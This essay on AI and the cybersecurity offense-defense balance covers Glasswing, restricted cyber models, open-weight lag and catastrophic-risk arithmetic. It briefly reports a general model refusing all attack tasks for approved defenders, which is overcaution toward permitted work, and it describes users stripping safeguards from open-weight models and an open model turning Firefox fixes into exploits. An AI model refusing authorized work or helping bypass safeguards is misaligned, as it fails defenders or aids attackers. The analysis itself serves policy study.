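If flaws are finite, as Mozilla argues, each one that defenders fix leaves one fewer for the next model to find. But the number of new flaws each model exposes can rise before it falls. Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws, and four successive models can find 50, 300, 700 and 900 of them. If defenders fix everything each model finds, the second model exposes 250 new flaws, the third 400 and the fourth 200. Someone who saw only the first three results might conclude that the supply was endless.

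The Linux kernel still seems to be on the rising part of this curve. TechSpot (2026) reports that the number of listed vulnerabilities fixed in each release has climbed to nearly 2,000, after several years at about 500. Programmers also keep adding code, which in the earlier calculation with new flaws was enough on its own to keep supplying attackers with flaws to exploit.

Models show no sign of leveling off at this work either. On ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit a given vulnerability, OpenAI's specialized security model went from 32.1 percent to 48.5 percent in one generation, which leaves plenty of room for another jump. Progress might stop mattering for a particular program before it stops in general, for instance if developers prove that the program cannot make a whole class of errors. For most software, letting defenders go first is the only one of the three that anyone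 can arrange now.

### Giving defenders each model first

Project Glasswing is the largest attempt to do this. Its launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and Anthropic promised participants up to $100 million in free use of Mythos Preview. In June 2026, Anthropic added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water and healthcare. It estimated that a major attack on a typical partner's software could affect more than 100 million people.

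Anthropic has since widened access in two ways. Its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes products in which a customer submits code and gets back a list of flaws and suggested patches. The customer never gives the model instructions directly, so there is no obvious way to ask for an exploit. The company also set aside $35 million in credits for people who secure open-source software.

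In October, Anthropic introduced three levels of direct access for security professionals it has vetted. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports a test of these levels on 50 hacking tasks with Claude Opus 5.5. Safeguards blocked all 50 tasks for ordinary users and 46 at the lowest level, which is for defensive work. They blocked none at the middle level, which is for people authorized to attack systems to test them, and the model completed 34 tasks, as many as it did with no safeguards. The highest level has the fewest safeguards and includes the original Glasswing partners.

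OpenAI has done something similar with GPT-6 Cyber, which it released in November only to selected customers. In a test of attacks on widely used server software, GPT-6 Cyber completed 95 percent of the tasks, while a version of OpenAI's general model GPT-6 Astra for approved defenders refused all of them, according to InternetUA's *OpenAI представила GPT-6 Cyber* (2026).

Glasswing's partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, and Anthropic's own scans of open-source software found another 5,500 by October. More than 33,000 are serious. Anthropic thinks the true total is at least five times higher, because only some partners answered its survey. Outsiders cannot check most of this. By November, VulnCheck could attribute only 442 published vulnerabilities to Anthropic, about 0.5 percent of all those published in 2026, and found that attackers had used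 two of them. But companies such as Microsoft and Cisco often fix flaws in their own products quietly, and those fixes never appear in Anthropic's public list (Cornelißen, 2026, *Glasswing*).

The two sets of figures are therefore compatible, and neither shows whether the program has worked. Few attacks on the flaws it found could mean that defenders fixed them in time, or that attackers would not have exploited them anyway. Partners also may not have fixed all of the 129,000 flaws found.

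### How long the head start lasts

A head start ends when attackers get a model as good as the one defenders have been using. The clearest way to get one is through *open-weight models*, which anyone can download, run and modify. Developers cannot monitor how people use these models or withdraw them once they are released, and users can often remove the safeguards.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, measures how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones at hacking. On 70 short tasks, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which had come out four months earlier. On a simulated 32-step attack against a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model nearly seven months older. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation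 also rated GLM-5.2's hacking skills as similar to those of Opus 4.6, and added that the model's safeguards allow it to help develop exploits.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a page of findings by a research group that tracks AI progress, has a more recent estimate, based on GLM-5.3.

| Source | What it compared | Open models' lag |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | Hacking, models from January to September 2025 | 6–10 months |
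| AISI | Hacking, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro (2026) | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI | Hacking, GLM-5.3 (October 2026) | 6–7 months |
| Epoch AI | General ability, January to May 2026 | 4 months |

The lag may be somewhat longer than most of these figures suggest. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 general tests and found a gap of 8 to 10 months on tests with private questions, but only 4 to 6 months on tests with public ones. Developers may find it easier to train a model for a test they can see. AISI also warns that its results do not predict whether open models will soon match the unusually large jump that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April.

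If a lag of six or seven months applies to Mythos Preview, its head start ended in October or November 2026. That was ample time for Firefox, whose users get new versions within days, but far too little for much open-source software, where most of the flaws Anthropic had reported were still unpatched in early November. Speeding up repairs by three months helps defenders as much as delaying attackers' models by three months, and it doesn't depend on secrecy.

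An open model can already write exploits for well-maintained software. Epoch AI had GLM-5.3 study security fixes that Mozilla had published in Firefox's source code but not yet sent to users. For six releases, the model turned such fixes into exploits that needed only one click from the victim, for about $1,000 each.

### Leaks, rivals and defenders without access

A restricted model can also reach attackers early. If a thief copied the model, defenders would lose their head start at once, and nobody could recall the copies. Each organization with direct access adds to the risk that an employee will misuse the model or an intruder will take over an employee's account. Anthropic requires new Glasswing partners to meet security standards, and products that return only patches reduce the danger further. Some danger remains because an attacker could submit someone else's program and use the list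 of flaws.

One company's restrictions also don't apply to its competitors' models. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, and thought those companies might release them without safeguards. Governments have not solved this problem. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing powerful models does not seem to cover open ones.

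However, open models are also useful to defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to respond to the July break-in, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can then stop millions. A critic quoted in the same article replies that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week but a hospital can't.

The hospital is also unlikely to be in the program. Anthropic says that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and software maintainers will probably need the most advanced tools, and in June it had about 200 partners. That number somewhat understates the program's reach, because a patch from Microsoft also protects companies outside Glasswing. But Microsoft cannot fix custom software made for one hospital. Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024), in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, warn that restricting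 access can slow the spread of defensive tools as well as offensive ones, and that groups with little access to AI become easier targets.

Letting defenders go first therefore helps a lot with the software that matters to the most people, and much less with everything else. It also has to work again for every new generation of models. If five companies each have to keep a dangerous model restricted for six months, and each has an independent 90 percent chance of doing so, the chance that all five succeed is about 59 percent.

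### The same odds with different stakes

Some attacks will succeed even if defenders have the advantage, and how much that matters depends on how much harm each one does. As an invented example, suppose attackers have a 1 percent chance each year of shutting down a large online service for a week, and the same chance of starting a pandemic. The outage would cost $1 billion, and the pandemic would kill 10 million people. Over a century, defenders should expect about one such outage and one such pandemic.

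Society can live with a billion-dollar outage once a century, but it would not knowingly accept a pandemic that kills 10 million people at the same rate. If each death counts as a loss of only $1 million, the pandemic costs $10 trillion, or 10,000 times as much as the outage. To make the expected yearly loss from the pandemic equal to that from the outage, defenders would have to cut the yearly chance of the pandemic from one in a hundred to one in a million.

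Recovery widens the difference between an outage and a pandemic. After an outage, a company restores its data, works out how the attackers got in and closes that route, so the next attack is less likely to succeed. Cybersecurity defenders have learned much of what they know this way. Survivors of a pandemic would learn from it too, but they could not bring back the dead. Against such harms, defenders need to be ready before the first successful attack, and they have to judge their defenses without having seen them fail.

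Nobody would be left to learn from a catastrophe from which civilization never recovers. If the risk of such a catastrophe is 1 percent a year, the chance of avoiding one for a century is 37 percent. For that chance to be 99 percent, the yearly risk has to be about one in 10,000.

This also makes it less reassuring that the danger is temporary. If the yearly chance of the pandemic is 1 percent for ten years and then falls to zero, the attackers' advantage is temporary, but there is still nearly a 10 percent chance that 10 million people die before it ends.

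Software and biological failures can each cause either recoverable or irreversible harm. Nobody can make stolen medical records private again after a thief publishes them, and a patient may die while a hospital's computers are down. Health workers can sometimes stop an outbreak after a handful of cases. Still, people can usually restore something after a software failure, unlike after the worst biological ones.

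### Attackers who move elsewhere

A defense that works well for its owner may do little for everyone else. Suppose 100 criminal gangs each attempt one break-in a year, half at banks and half at clinics, and one attempt in ten succeeds, making ten successful break-ins a year. The banks then improve their security until only one attempt in a hundred succeeds there. If the gangs carry on as before, the total falls to 5.5. If they all switch to clinics, the total returns to ten, and clinics suffer twice as many break-ins as before.

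Real displacement is rarely so complete. A foreign intelligence service that wants a particular ministry's files has little use for a clinic's. The gangs presumably chose banks because banks had more money, so some may decide clinics aren't worth the trouble and give up. Displacement can also make matters worse if the new target is less profitable but more important to the public, such as a clinic whose patients can die if it stops working.

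How much attackers gain by switching targets depends on whether the defense is shared. When a flaw is fixed in a software library that thousands of companies use, every company that installs the fix is protected, so an attacker who relied on the flaw can't use it against another of them. A defense that only one organization can afford sends attackers to other organizations instead. Governments and AI companies with limited money can therefore often do more good by paying for shared repairs than by helping one organization at a time.

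Attackers may change methods as well as targets, for example by stealing passwords instead of exploiting flaws. A calculation that covered only the exploitation of flaws would then show defenders winning, even though the number of break-ins stayed about the same.

### How many people are able to attack

The number of successful attacks each year is roughly

capable attackers × attempts per attacker × chance that an attempt succeeds

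The offense-defense balance mainly affects the last of these. If better defenses cut an attack's chance of success from 10 percent to 1 percent, but cheaper tools let 100 times as many people try, ten times as many attacks will succeed.

Hacking tools are quickly becoming cheaper. AISI compared the cost of two models on the hacking tasks that both solved every time. At advertised prices, DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task, while Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model from five months earlier, cost $12.50. Defenders save just as much on the same work, but a company still has only one code base to protect, while lower prices may bring in attackers who could not have afforded to start.

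Most of these newcomers will probably want money, and ordinary policing can deter some of them. It is less likely to deter the few who might want to start a pandemic.

### The argument from history

The economics writer Maxwell Tabarrok doubts that AI will change the balance between attackers and defenders much, because earlier technologies did not. The cost of computing has fallen about ten-million-fold since the 1970s, yet computer crime has neither died out nor overwhelmed the internet. The American military's spending on cybersecurity has grown by only about 4 percent a year, roughly in line with the online economy. The share of the world's population killed in war swung widely between 1400 and 2013 but showed almost no long-run trend, even though armies went from swords to nuclear weapons. The cost of reading a human genome has fallen about a million-fold without any visible rise in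 biological attacks.

Tabarrok's tentative explanation is that attackers also have to defend. An invading army must hold the land it takes, and hackers must protect their own computers. A technology that makes attacking easier therefore helps and hurts the same people. Tabarrok concludes that anyone who expects AI to be different has to show why.

Critics have replied that the outcomes Tabarrok counts do not measure the balance between attackers and defenders. The number of war deaths may depend mostly on how much suffering a country will accept before it gives up. The amount of crime can also stay steady while the balance changes a great deal, because people put valuable things online only when they can protect them. Encryption, for example, has shifted the balance enormously toward defenders since the Second World War, when teams of brilliant people could break an enemy's codes. Today anyone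 can download software whose encryption no government is known to be able to break, but crime figures hardly reflect the change.

The record is also weak evidence about rare catastrophes. If the yearly chance of a collapse of civilization had been 0.5 percent since 1400, there would still have been about a 5 percent chance of getting through six centuries without one. The same yearly chance would give a 39 percent chance of collapse over the next hundred years. The record is also skewed because people can only look back on a history that somebody survived. For cheap biotechnology, the record is much shorter. Even if the yearly chance of a disaster were 26 percent, there would be about a 5 percent chance of going ten years without one. Cheaper genome sequencing was also never likely to produce many attacks, because reading a genome is a different skill from building a pathogen.

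Tabarrok's explanation fits states better than terrorists. A government that attacks its neighbor has cities and an army to lose, but someone who wants to start a pandemic and does not expect to survive it has almost nothing to defend. Very few such people have had the necessary skills until now, so their small part in the historical record is weak evidence about a world where AI supplies them.

The argument is somewhat persuasive for ordinary computer crime, though. Companies and governments have responded to each new wave of attacks by spending more and changing how they work, and they will probably do so again. Anyone who predicts that AI will make the internet unusable should explain why that response would fail this time. But past success in adjusting is much less reassuring about an attack so harmful that even one would be unacceptable.
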